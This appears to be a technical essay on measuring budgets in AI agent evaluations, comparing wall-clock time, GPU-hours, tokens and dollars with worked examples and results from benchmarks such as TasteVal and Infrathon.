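| Model | Solved with limits (%) | Solved without limits (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | 9.2 |
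| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8 | 42.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | 68.8 | 73.7 | 4.9 |

GPT-5.2-codex led GPT-5.2 by six points with the limits and trailed it by one point without them. Each score has a margin of error of at least three points, so the reversal could be due to chance. Most of the gains from lifting the limits came from a handful of tasks that had repeatedly run out of time. Gupta and colleagues found in their logs that slow replies, retries and shared network bandwidth had used up time meant for problem-solving. But they lifted both limits together, so the table does not show how much of each gain was due to the extra time.

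Memory alone can have a large effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that one Claude model, tested on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, scored 6 points higher with no resource cap than with strict enforcement of the recommended amounts. On SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, five times the memory added 1.54 points. A run with a token budget can also crash when it runs out of memory, so these effects are not an argument against time in particular. On time itself, Anthropic reports only an impression that pass rates change with the time of day, probably because the servers are busier at some hours.

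Evaluators have several ways to keep such delays out of the results. *ARE* (2025), a platform for testing general assistants, stops the simulated clock during each model call and then advances it by the time the generation took, so time lost to repeated server errors does not count. Earlier real-time runs on the platform were not reproducible, and rate limits lowered the scores. *MorpheusAI* restarts a run with the full four hours if the provider or the test environment fails, but not if the agent's own simulation times out.

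*Avalon-M1* reconstructs the time from logs instead. Each agent has its own clock, which advances by the measured time of its tool calls and the estimated time of the model's work. If an agent receives a message sent later than the time on its own clock, its clock moves forward to the sending time. The total time is the latest reading on any agent's clock. This method removes the effect of server load but not the parallelism problem, because it still measures only the longest chain of dependent work.

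*Second Thought* (2026), which has agents reason while their tools run, shows why such corrections can be necessary. Its main runs took place over different periods with changing server speeds, so their times were not comparable. In a controlled repeat, the method cut the median time per task from 256.9 to 229.0 seconds.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids most of the problem by allowing eight hours for every task, so the strongest models rarely or never reach the limit. Scores then depend much less on server speed, but time no longer works as a budget. The other corrections also have drawbacks. For example, a clock that leaves out queueing will overstate what a team with a real deadline can get done, because the team has to wait in the provider's queue.

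### One model at two speeds

Providers also sell speed directly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, or $8 and $40 in fast mode, which produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the model and its capabilities are the same at both speeds.

Suppose that an agent works in cycles. In each cycle, Opus 5.5 reads 35,000 input tokens and writes 18,000 output tokens, and then a five-minute experiment runs. At an assumed 60 tokens per second, the writing takes five minutes at standard speed and two minutes in fast mode. A cycle therefore takes 10 minutes and costs $0.50 in inference at standard speed (0.035 × $4 + 0.018 × $20), or 7 minutes and $1.00 in fast mode. The scores in this table are invented:

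| Score | Cycles needed | Time, standard | Time, fast | Inference cost, standard | Inference cost, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 6 | 60 min | 42 min | $3 | $6 |
| 0.42 | 12 | 120 min | 84 min | $6 | $12 |
| 0.50 | 24 | 240 min | 168 min | $12 | $24 |

Fast mode leaves the token curve unchanged. It moves the time curve left, because the agent reaches every score in 70% of the usual time, and the dollar curve right, because every score costs twice as much.

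Switching to fast mode can also change which agent ranks higher. Suppose a rival agent reaches a score of 0.42 in 100 minutes for $9. It is faster but more expensive than the Opus agent at standard speed, and slower but cheaper than the Opus agent in fast mode.

The time saved depends on the share of the run, *g*, that the agent spends on generation. A full 2.5-fold speed-up multiplies the length of the run by 1 − 0.6*g*. For an agent that divides its time as Sonnet 5 did, with *g* at 27%, fast mode would save 16% of the time and double the inference bill. The real saving can be smaller because a run labelled as fast may not be fast throughout. In Claude Code, Anthropic switches a session to standard speed when it reaches the fast-mode rate limit. Evaluators can check the speed in the usage data that the provider returns with each reply.

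Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks, where quick replies matter less. This makes sense for the inference bill, but a research agent may also be holding rented GPUs while its model writes. In the example, fast mode adds $0.50 to each cycle and shortens it by three minutes, so it lowers the total cost if the GPUs cost more than $10 an hour. With one GPU at $3 an hour, the total is $1.00 per cycle at standard speed and $1.35 in fast mode. With eight GPUs at that rate, it is $4.50 at standard speed and $3.80 in fast mode, so fast mode moves the dollar curve to the left as well.

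## GPU-hours as the budget

A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so eight GPUs used for three hours make 24 GPU-hours. A budget in this unit limits the compute for experiments and normally excludes the compute that runs the agent's own model, so switching that model to a fast mode doesn't necessarily change a curve plotted against GPU-hours.

That depends on how the evaluator counts GPU-hours. Some evaluators count every hour for which a run holds a GPU, and others count only the hours in which the GPU is busy. The six-hour run in the invented log earlier held one GPU for 6.0 hours but used it for 4.6. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count time on the GPUs that score the agent's work.

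### Reserved GPUs and scoring GPUs

Hu and colleagues count all the GPUs that Infrathon reserves, including those for scoring. The budget of a run is

GPU-hours = hours × (work GPUs + judge GPUs + backend GPUs)

The agent develops and tests its code on the work GPUs, and the judge GPUs run hidden tests on the versions it submits. One task also needs backend GPUs, which run a language model for other agents while the agent under test improves the scheduling of their requests. The split varies a good deal between tasks:

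| Task | Hours | Work GPUs | Judge GPUs | Backend GPUs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most tasks on single operations | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 24 |
| Data transfer and matrix multiplication across GPUs | 12 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 192 |
| Choosing which parts of a model's working memory to keep | 24 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 192 |
| Scheduling requests from many coding agents | 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 48 |

The data-transfer task and the memory task each have a budget of 192 GPU-hours. The agent gets 96 of those hours for its own work on the data-transfer task and 24 on the memory task. The memory task's hidden tests cover 1,812 texts, compared with 63 in the tests the agent can run itself, which probably explains why the task uses seven GPUs for judging.

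Across all 150 runs, the agents' work environments accounted for 4,320 of the 11,376 GPU-hours (38%), judging for 6,768 (59%), and the backend for 288 (3%). Using the total as a measure of the agents' own experiment compute would overestimate it by a factor of about 2.6.

Each run reserves its judge GPUs from start to finish, so an agent can't save GPU-hours by submitting less often. On any one task, reserved GPU-hours equal elapsed hours times a constant, so changing the axis from hours to reserved GPU-hours can't change which agent is ahead. Counting only the hours when the GPUs are busy can change it, because some agents leave them idle longer than others.

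### Busy GPUs

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026), a benchmark that tests how well language models choose and interpret experiments, counts busy hours. Each run has one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, and ends after 40 busy hours or 120 elapsed hours, whichever comes first. Time the model spends reasoning or waiting for its provider counts towards the 40 hours only if an experiment is running.

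The median run by a model lasted 48 hours, so counting reserved time would have raised its GPU-hour total by about a fifth. Human experts with the same limits worked for a median of 67 hours. Counting reserved time would have added many more hours to their totals, when the GPU was idle while they decided what to do. The elapsed-time limit rarely mattered, since only 1.3% of the models' runs reached it and none of the experts' did.

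TasteVal counts a GPU as busy for as long as nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring tool, reports utilization above zero. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines utilization as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel (a program on the GPU) was running. A sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* defines the nvidia-smi figure the same way. A kernel that runs for an hour on a small part of the chip therefore uses as much of the budget as an hour-long training job that fills it.

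This rule doesn't count CPU work, so a model could filter training text for hours on its TasteVal machine's 16 virtual CPU cores without using any of its GPU budget. Scoring does use the budget, though it typically takes under ten minutes. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run, and at ten minutes each, scoring them would have taken about four of the 40 hours.

### Hours on different chips

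A newer GPU can do several times as much work in an hour as an older one, so a budget has to name the chip, as in "40 H100-hours". Comparing budgets on different chips requires a conversion. Suppose a training script takes 20 minutes on one chip and 50 minutes on another. For this script, an hour on the faster chip does as much work as 2.5 hours on the slower one, so a 40-hour budget on the faster chip converts to 100 hours on the slower one.

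The factor of 2.5 may be wrong for another script, because calculation speed limits some jobs and the chip's data-transfer speed limits others. Infrathon has both kinds. Hu and colleagues score ten of the eleven single-operation tasks in trillions of calculations per second and the other in gigabytes moved per second. A new chip that triples calculation speed but doubles data-transfer speed would need a different factor for each kind. Some jobs also need more memory than an older chip has.

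Timing a job similar to the benchmark's tasks gives a better conversion factor between GPU types than comparing manufacturers' peak speeds. The simplest option is to avoid conversion by using one GPU type throughout, as Infrathon and TasteVal both do with 80 GB H100s.

### The design of TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. The model under evaluation, called the Researcher, describes each experiment in words and never writes or runs the code. A second agent, the Coder, implements and runs the experiment and reports the results. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the Researcher's own coding ability should not affect the score.

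Two monitoring models keep the Researcher and Coder roles separate. One rejects experiment descriptions so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions, and the other rejects reports in which the Coder gives advice. The Researcher runs one experiment at a time, can cancel it at any point, and has to continue until its budget runs out.

The eight tasks are secret, so that no model can train on them. They include selecting training data, training language models and modelling human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn published one similar task that they did not use, in which the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. A fixed script then trains a small model on that text, and the score is the model's error on other text.

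Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026, running each model six times on each task. They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who directed the same Coder within the same limits and could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt on each task is the expert baseline. This standard is demanding because it compares the average of a model's runs with the best of about three experts.

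Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether splitting the work between two agents held the models back. When Opus 4.8 did all the work itself, its result was almost the same.

### Two multipliers from the same runs

The compute multiplier is the number of GPU-hours the expert baseline needs to reach a score, divided by the number the model needs to reach the same score. It measures the model's horizontal lead over the experts when the budget axis is in GPU-hours.

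Two runs rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of the weaker run. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1.0 after 40 GPU-hours, while the model passes 1.0 at 20 GPU-hours and finishes at 1.5. The expert's run is weaker, so they compare the runs at 1.0. The expert used the whole budget of 40 GPU-hours to reach that score and the model used 20, so the compute multiplier is 40/20 = 2.

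When the model finishes with a lower score than the experts, the two are compared at the model's final score, and the model's compute is the full 40 hours. OpenAI's o1 has a multiplier of 0.07, so the experts needed about 2.8 hours to match the score o1 reached in 40.

The weaker run counts as 40 hours even if it reached its final score long before then. If the expert in the example had reached 1.0 at hour 12 and then stopped improving, the model's multiplier would still be 2, although the expert reached 1.0 eight hours before the model did. The rule is defensible because the expert's other 28 hours produced nothing better, so a higher score would have taken the expert more than 40 hours.

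The performance multiplier ignores when a run reached its score. It is

(*y* − *y*_naive) / (*y*_expert − *y*_naive)

where *y* is the model's final score, *y*_expert is the expert baseline's and *y*_naive is that of a deliberately weak solution. In the example, the performance multiplier is 1.5.

Jaffe and Sherburn then average over runs and tasks. For compute multipliers they use geometric means, so that 2 and 0.5 average to 1. A direct comparison with the experts works poorly for very weak models, because every run that ends below the experts' first submission gets the same multiplier. Each model is therefore compared with whichever of three references is closest to it in release date: GPT-4, the experts or Opus 5.0. Models that overlap with two references provide the conversion between them. Here are some of the results:

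| Model | Compute multiplier (95% CI) | Performance multiplier (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 (0.39–0.98) |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 (0.06–0.48) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

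The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can vary by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any single model's multiplier.

### Doubling every 3.0 months or every 14.6 months

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since (95% CI 1.7–5.0). The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026 (95% CI 8.4–29.8), with no statistically significant change in pace.

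Both figures come from the same runs, but they differ because score-at-budget curves flatten. Suppose that, late in a run, each doubling of GPU-hours adds 0.10 to the score. The expert scores 0.90 after 20 GPU-hours and 1.00 after 40, and would score 1.10 after 80. A model that needs half as many GPU-hours to reach each score would score 1.10 after 40. One that needs a quarter as many would score 1.20, and one that needs an eighth would score 1.30. An eightfold compute multiplier therefore raises the final score by only 30%.

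The flattening of the experts' curve could also explain why growth sped up only in the compute multiplier. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the compute multiplier rose roughly tenfold and the performance multiplier about threefold. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the compute multiplier rose about eightfold and the performance multiplier only 1.6-fold. We would expect this pattern if the experts' curve is steep at the low scores of older models and nearly flat at the scores of recent ones. Steady progress in final scores would then appear as accelerating progress in GPU-hours. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test this explanation, and the wide intervals are consistent with others.

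The 3.0-month figure therefore does not mean research results become twice as good every three months. The figure matters most to a team that is short of GPUs and wants to reach a known level of performance. A team that will use its 40 GPU-hours regardless learns more from the performance multiplier.

In Jaffe and Sherburn's runs, the ranking of the models hardly depended on the size of the budget. When they cut all runs off at five hours, the order by compute multiplier had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the order at 40 hours. This is only weak evidence that the order of close rivals is stable, because a high correlation is easy to get with models as far apart as GPT-4 and Opus 5.5. In Infrathon, the leader changed between a quarter and half of the budget.

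### Experiments as the scarce resource

GPU-hours are the natural budget unit if experiment compute is what limits AI research. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the evidence on this as mixed. Much depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace compute, and gets opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, labour and compute are strong substitutes. In a model that accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the largest scale, they are strong complements, so extra thinking achieves little without extra compute. If the second model is right, the score per GPU-hour is close to what a research laboratory most needs to know, but if thinking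 can replace experiments, a GPU-hour budget fails to count that thinking.

The unit also shows how well an agent chooses its experiments, at least when everything else is equal. In TasteVal, all models have the same Coder and the same chip, so a model can raise its score per GPU-hour only by asking for better experiments or reading the results better. In the transcripts, the strongest human experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, but it kept improving for longer than older models. 43% of its runs made progress after hour 30, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

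TasteVal rewards a fairly narrow kind of choice. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none had a structural component that was new to the literature. The tasks also come with quick, reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

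A result in units of compute is also useful for forecasting. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI does not yet speed up its own development enough to sustain the acceleration. This estimate leaves out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added their own trend and found that progress would sustain itself under most plausible assumptions if AI directs all experiments and no research money goes to people.

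### Free thinking

TasteVal doesn't limit the Researcher's tokens, and the 120-hour limit left most runs plenty of time to think. Reasoning can replace some experiments, because a model that can predict a result doesn't have to use GPU time to get it. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Recent models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing the run's previous score and the estimated minimum that random variation allows.

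The amount of reasoning can also affect where a model ranks. Opus 5.0 had compute multipliers of 0.58, 0.97 and 1.29 at low, medium and maximum reasoning effort. Opus 4.8 had 0.84 at maximum effort, so Opus 5.0 ranked below it at low effort and above it at maximum. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order could be due to chance. Still, a chart of score against GPU-hours would show all these runs at the same budget.

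Jaffe and Sherburn also made Opus 5.0 reason more. In a harness called ReAct-Super-Think, the model cannot sit idle while an experiment is running until it has generated 200,000 tokens. On six tasks, the model was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as in the normal harness, at 53% higher total cost. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. But the model did work differently, often writing down numerical predictions before seeing a result, setting conditions for stopping an experiment early and searching the literature more widely.

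A GPU-hour axis shows a gain of 1.38 but not the added expense that comes with it. If the gain is real and costs build up evenly during a run, the model reaches a given score with 1/1.38 of the GPU-hours, but each of those hours comes with 1.53 times the total cost. The same score therefore costs 1.53/1.38 times as much, or about 11% more. The omitted cost can be larger than the GPU cost. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, of which 40 hours of GPU time made up only $100. Evaluators who plot scores against GPU-hours should therefore publish token counts as well.

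### One GPU and a cluster

A compute multiplier of 2 in TasteVal means that a model needs half the time on the same hardware, not that it could use half the hardware for the same time. Forty GPU-hours can be one GPU for 40 hours or 40 GPUs for one hour. If every experiment takes an hour on one GPU, a single GPU runs 40 experiments in sequence, and each can build on the results so far, whereas 40 GPUs run them all at once, so all 40 must be chosen in advance.

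One long run and four runs of a quarter of the length use the same number of GPU-hours, but they can lead to different results. Hu and colleagues compared the two options with two models. The best of the four short runs did about as well as the long run on single operations, but clearly worse on whole systems.

Working with a cluster also takes skills that running experiments on a single GPU does not require. An agent has to choose a set of experiments that are informative together, and decide whether to give all the GPUs to one large job or divide them among many small ones. TasteVal's Researcher does not make these decisions, because it runs one experiment at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn think the multiplier for parallel compute is probably growing faster than the serial one, but they have not measured it.

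Using a single GPU also keeps experiments small. The language model in TasteVal's published example has about 33.5 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model has. Chan and colleagues note that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale, although researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. A high score per GPU-hour on one H100 is good evidence about a laboratory's largest experiments only to the extent that such extrapolation works.

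## Tokens as the budget

A token budget limits the work of the agent's own model, which GPU-hours leave out. Providers report several kinds of token. In each call, the input tokens cover the instructions, the list of tools, the history of the run and the latest results. Cached input tokens are those that repeat the start of an earlier call. The provider can reuse its stored work on them, so they take less computation than new tokens and usually cost less. Output tokens include visible text, tool calls and reasoning tokens, which the model writes before it answers or calls a tool. Providers normally bill reasoning tokens as output, but many hide the text or show only a summary.

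### Why input grows faster than the run

A model has no memory of earlier calls, so a simple harness sends the whole history again at every step. Suppose the instructions take 10,000 tokens and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500 and the tools return 1,500. Step 1 reads 10,000 tokens, step 2 reads 12,000 and step 200 reads 408,000. The total input after *n* steps is

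*I*(*n*) = 10,000*n* + 2,000 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows roughly with its square. By step 200, the second term makes up 95% of the total.

Many harnesses slow this growth by replacing old history with a summary. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, this happens when the history passes 130,000 tokens, about 65% of what the most limited model can read at once. Suppose that the harness in the example does the same, and that each summary cuts the next call's input to 20,000 tokens:

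| Steps | Visible output (millions) | Input, full history (millions) | Input, with summaries (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.025 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 41.8 | 14.3 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 163.6 | 30.5 |

The last column includes the calls that write the summaries, since the model rereads the old history for each one. Doubling the run from 200 to 400 steps multiplies the total input by 3.9 with the full history but only by 2.1 with summaries. With summaries, the input per call moves up and down between 20,000 and 130,000 tokens, so the total grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. However, a summary can omit details, and an agent that loses the record of a failed experiment may repeat it.

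Rereading also means that checking on a training job uses many tokens. If the agent rereads its full history, a check at step 200 uses 408,000 input tokens, even if the job is still running. An agent that checks every minute can use up its token budget while it waits, but sleeping too long between checks wastes only time.

### Three ways to count

McFadyen and colleagues add up all the input, output and reasoning tokens of the model under test. They leave out the tokens of a second model, which grades some of the answers and checks whether the first model is repeating itself.

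Hu and colleagues count only the visible text and tool calls that the agents in Infrathon write, not their hidden reasoning. They run the text of all six models through the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), OpenAI's o200k_base, and remove duplicates.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Escher-Loop*, use a weighted count. In their system, a language model rewrites programs that solve mathematical problems, and also rewrites the prompts that guide this work. The provider charged a quarter as much for input as for output, so they define

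*T* = output + 0.25 × input

and give each method 10 million of these equivalent tokens per problem.

To compare the three rules, take the 200-step run from the example and add 1,000 reasoning tokens per step, which the harness does not keep in the history:

| Counting rule | Full history (millions) | With summaries (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 42.1 | 14.6 |
| Output + 0.25 × input | 10.8 | 3.9 |
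| Visible output | 0.1 | 0.1 |

With the full history, the first rule gives about 420 times as many tokens as the third. Summarizing cuts the first two totals by almost two thirds but leaves visible output unchanged. (The last row excludes the 0.03 million output tokens in the summaries themselves.) Under a cap of 14.6 million tokens of all kinds, the agent could take 200 steps with summaries but only 115 with the full history. Under a cap on visible output, it could take the same number of steps with either harness.

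A total that counts every token mostly measures rereading. Only about 0.4 million of the 41.8 million input tokens in the full-history run are new, and the other 99% repeat earlier calls. A provider can read most of those from its cache, so the total greatly overstates the computation. Visible output understates it, because it leaves out reading and hidden reasoning. It comes closer to measuring how much the agent did than what the run required.

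The right way to count tokens can depend on the question. McFadyen and colleagues use the all-inclusive total for their score-at-budget curves, but count only output tokens when they ask whether newer models solve tasks more efficiently. Newer models needed fewer output tokens on four of six benchmarks. An all-inclusive count would have mixed this difference with the effect of rereading, which depends partly on the harness.

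The weighted count comes closest to the inference bill, but its weight is a price ratio. Claude Opus 5.5's input costs a fifth as much as its output, so the same reasoning would give a weight of 0.20. The full-history run would then come to 8.7 million equivalent tokens instead of 10.8 million, which would put it within a 10-million budget. The weight is also the same for cached and new input.

### Converting turns and hours into tokens

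Published results often come without a token limit. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published descriptions of tests on the benchmarks in their study and found no token limit in 42. Existing limits cover different kinds of tokens. FrontierMath's usual limit covers all tokens, HealthBench's covers only output tokens, and one test of Kimi K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam allowed 96,000 thinking tokens.

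Other benchmarks limit turns (one turn is one reply by the model) or time. To put these limits on a token axis, McFadyen and colleagues used their own runs, which had much larger budgets. For each run, they recorded how many tokens the agent had used by the point where the published limit would have stopped it. They averaged these totals over tasks and runs for each model, and then took the median across models:

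| Benchmark | Published limit | Equivalent in total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 50 to 250 turns | 473,000 to 16 million |
| TerminalBench | 10 minutes to 3.3 hours | 932,000 to 7.3 million |

Five times as many turns correspond to about 34 times as many tokens, more than the 25 times expected if tokens grew with the square of the number of turns. Twenty times as much time corresponds to only about eight times as many tokens. One likely reason is that many runs end well before 3.3 hours.

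The conversion assumes that the Institute's agents used tokens at the same rate as the agents in the published tests. This is a strong assumption, since summarizing alone changed the total by a factor of three in the example above. The conversion also assumes that agents with a 50-turn limit would have worked the same way as agents without one, but an agent told about the limit might put more commands into each turn. The time conversion also depends on server speed, which token budgets are meant to avoid.

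Research agents would need their own conversion. The Institute's harness stops any command that runs for more than three minutes, so its agents could not wait for long commands to finish. An agent that spends most of an hour waiting for a training job uses far fewer tokens in that hour. McFadyen and colleagues use the converted figures only to mark typical budgets on their charts and to calculate the gains beyond them, and rough figures are enough for both.

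Limits on messages raise the same difficulty. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents judge research ideas, for instance by predicting which of four papers will be cited most. It allows 15, 30 or 50 messages and describes these as low, medium and high compute. With the full history from the earlier example, 15 steps would take 0.36 million input tokens and 50 steps 2.95 million, so the high budget would be about eight times the low one in tokens but only 3.3 times in messages. Ye and colleagues warn that results from message limits may not carry over to other ways of limiting cost.

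### The case for tokens

Tokens are easy to log because providers return the counts with each reply. A harness can add them up and stop the run after any call. If it summarizes the context at 130,000 tokens and limits reasoning to 16,000 per call, as in the Institute's tests, the last call can push the total past a cap of 5 million tokens by about 3% at most.

Server load does not use up a token budget, because tokens count the same whether a reply is slow or fast. An evaluator can also repeat a failed run without giving the agent an advantage. McFadyen and colleagues repeated every run in which a single call took longer than 90 minutes. Unlike a time limit, a token budget also counts the extra work of parallel agents.

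Token counts also stay valid when prices change. If a provider halves its prices, a run that used 10 million tokens last year still used 10 million, and a new run of the same model can go on the same chart. A weighted count loses this advantage if the evaluator updates the weight to follow prices.

Tokens are therefore a good unit for comparing harnesses around the same model. Liu and colleagues compare their system with a fixed, hand-written method, using a mix of two settings of one model, Gemini 3 Flash. On a problem about fitting as many points as possible into an 11-dimensional space, their system's best score within the budget averaged 0.963, against 0.786 for the fixed method. Because both sides use the same model, neither score benefits from a different tokenizer or from a larger model doing more work per token.

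### Tokens from different models

Comparing different models is harder because each developer has its own tokenizer. The same training script might be 10,000 tokens for one model and 12,500 for another, so with equal token budgets, the second model could read and write only 80% as much text. A common tokenizer, as in Infrathon, corrects for this, but evaluators can apply it only to text they can see. They can't convert hidden reasoning into common tokens, even if the provider reports how many tokens it took.

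A token from a large model also takes more computation than one from a small model. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter it uses (parameters are the numbers it learned in training), plus extra work that grows with the length of the history. A model that uses 200 billion parameters per token therefore does about ten times as much computation on a million tokens as one that uses 20 billion. Some large models use only a small share of their parameters for any one token, so total size is a poor guide to computation. Many developers don't publish the total or the number used per token, so outsiders usually can't convert tokens into computation for the leading models.

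Hidden reasoning makes visible token counts especially hard to compare. Hu and colleagues set all six models to their maximum reasoning effort and counted 36.39 million visible output tokens over 150 runs, or about 243,000 per run. The hidden reasoning, which this count excludes, could be several times larger, and its share could differ between models. A model that plans in its visible messages will appear to use more tokens than one that does the same planning in hidden reasoning.

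Among the three open models in that test, more visible output tended to go with better results. On 15 of 25 tasks, the model that wrote the most also scored best, where chance would give about eight. But this may reflect differences between the models more than a benefit of writing more. Qwen 3.8 Flash, the strongest of the three, also wrote the most overall, at 8.18 million tokens. On one matrix-multiplication task, GLM 5.3 Flash took 1,715 actions, almost twice Qwen's 884, but its code ran less than half as fast.

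These problems matter less when the gap between two agents is large. If one agent reaches a score with a tenth of another's tokens, a 25% difference between tokenizers can't explain the gap. But that agent may use ten times as much computation per token, in which case it didn't use less computing power overall.

### What experiments add

No token count includes the compute used for experiments. Infrathon's agents had about 29 GPU-hours per run for their own development work, and none of this appears in the 243,000 visible tokens per run. An agent can start a training job of any length with a few hundred tokens. Suppose two agents each use 2 million tokens and run 20 experiments on one GPU, but one agent's experiments take five minutes each and the other's take five hours each. The first agent uses 1.7 GPU-hours and the second uses 100, yet both results would appear at the same point on a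 token axis.

An agent can also save tokens by running more experiments. For example, it can write a short script that tries 50 learning rates instead of reasoning about which one to use. This is sensible under a token budget, but it would be wasteful for a team short of GPUs.

Leaving out the compute that experiments use matters least when the experiments are short and run on an ordinary processor, though it can still affect scores. The best program that Liu and colleagues found for the 11-dimensional problem searches for up to 280 seconds each time it runs, and a program that searched for longer might score higher without using more tokens. But a few minutes on an ordinary processor cost very little, so a token budget still covers most of what the agent's run consumes.

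Leaving GPU time out of the budget matters most for tasks in which the agent decides how much training to run, such as improving a language model, choosing its training data or searching for good training settings. In the 24-hour tests by Brilliantov and colleagues, renting the GPU cost at least about twice as much as the inference, so a token axis would have left out most of the cost. The distortion is smaller when the task fixes the length of each experiment, because agents that run the same number of experiments then use similar amounts of GPU time. When the agent sets the length, an evaluator who limits tokens also needs to limit GPU-hours. Otherwise, the agent can raise its score by running larger experiments without using more tokens.

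## Dollars as the budget

A dollar budget puts inference and experiment compute on one scale, and it can include the time of people as well. The cost of a run is

*C* = Σ *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ + *G* × *r* + *H* × *w*

where *n*ᵢ is the number of tokens of kind *i* and *p*ᵢ their price, *G* is the number of GPU-hours and *r* the rental rate, and *H* is the hours of human work and *w* the wage. The first term is a sum because providers charge different prices for new input, cached input and output. Renters usually pay for every hour they hold a GPU, so *G* should count reserved hours.

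With a single budget in dollars, the agent can decide how to divide the money, whereas separate caps on each activity would fix the division in advance. In RSIGym, Meng and colleagues show the agent the cost of each call and its remaining balance, and the agent chooses how much to spend on generating data, training and testing. When the money runs out, the system stops any training job still in progress.

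### What evaluators include

Few evaluators count every term of the dollar cost. *AgentDiscover* (2026), a system that searches for better algorithms, plots best-so-far scores against inference cost alone. On one programming-contest problem, it matched the contest winner after spending $22.34, while the strongest rival method needed $72.97, so its horizontal lead is a factor of about 3.3. *Beyond a Better Score* (2026), in which agents develop machine-learning models for physics data, also counts only inference cost, although its agents train models on GPUs.

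| Source | Inference | Experiment compute | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | all agents in the run | $2.50 per GPU-hour | $119 an hour |
| METR | the agent's calls | GPU rental | $150 an hour |
| Meng and colleagues | excludes the research agent's own | data generation, training, testing | none |
| *AgentDiscover* | billed amount | none | none |
| *Beyond a Better Score* | list price | none | none |

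In the first two rows, the human work is what people did to get the results the agents have to match. None of the five counts the time people spend supervising an agent, which can cost more than the GPUs. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that worked on neural-network designs for about ten weeks. It used about 2,400 GPU-hours, which would cost $6,000 at $2.50 an hour. Researchers also supervised it for one to two hours on each day it was active. If it was active on 50 days, that is 50 to 100 hours, or $7,500 to $15,000 at $150 an hour.

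### List price, price paid and the provider's own cost

The list price of a token is what the provider publishes. The price paid is what the customer pays after discounts and surcharges. The provider's cost is what it spends on chips, electricity and staff to run the model, and providers rarely publish it.

Most evaluators use list prices because they can't easily get a bill for a single run. *E2SIM* (2026), which simulates everyday human behaviour, ran many experiments at once on the same account and could not separate their charges. Its estimates from token counts and list prices were about 2% above the real bills.

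Such close agreement requires the right pricing rules. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) had to account for GPT-6 Astra's surcharge on requests above 272,000 input tokens, which doubles the input price and raises the output price by half. It also had to apply peak rates during working hours in Shanghai, so a day-long run could include tokens at both peak and off-peak rates. Token counts can also be wrong. *BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse microscope images, used the provider's bills for Claude Code because that harness spreads a run over several sessions and the evaluators' own counts missed some tokens.

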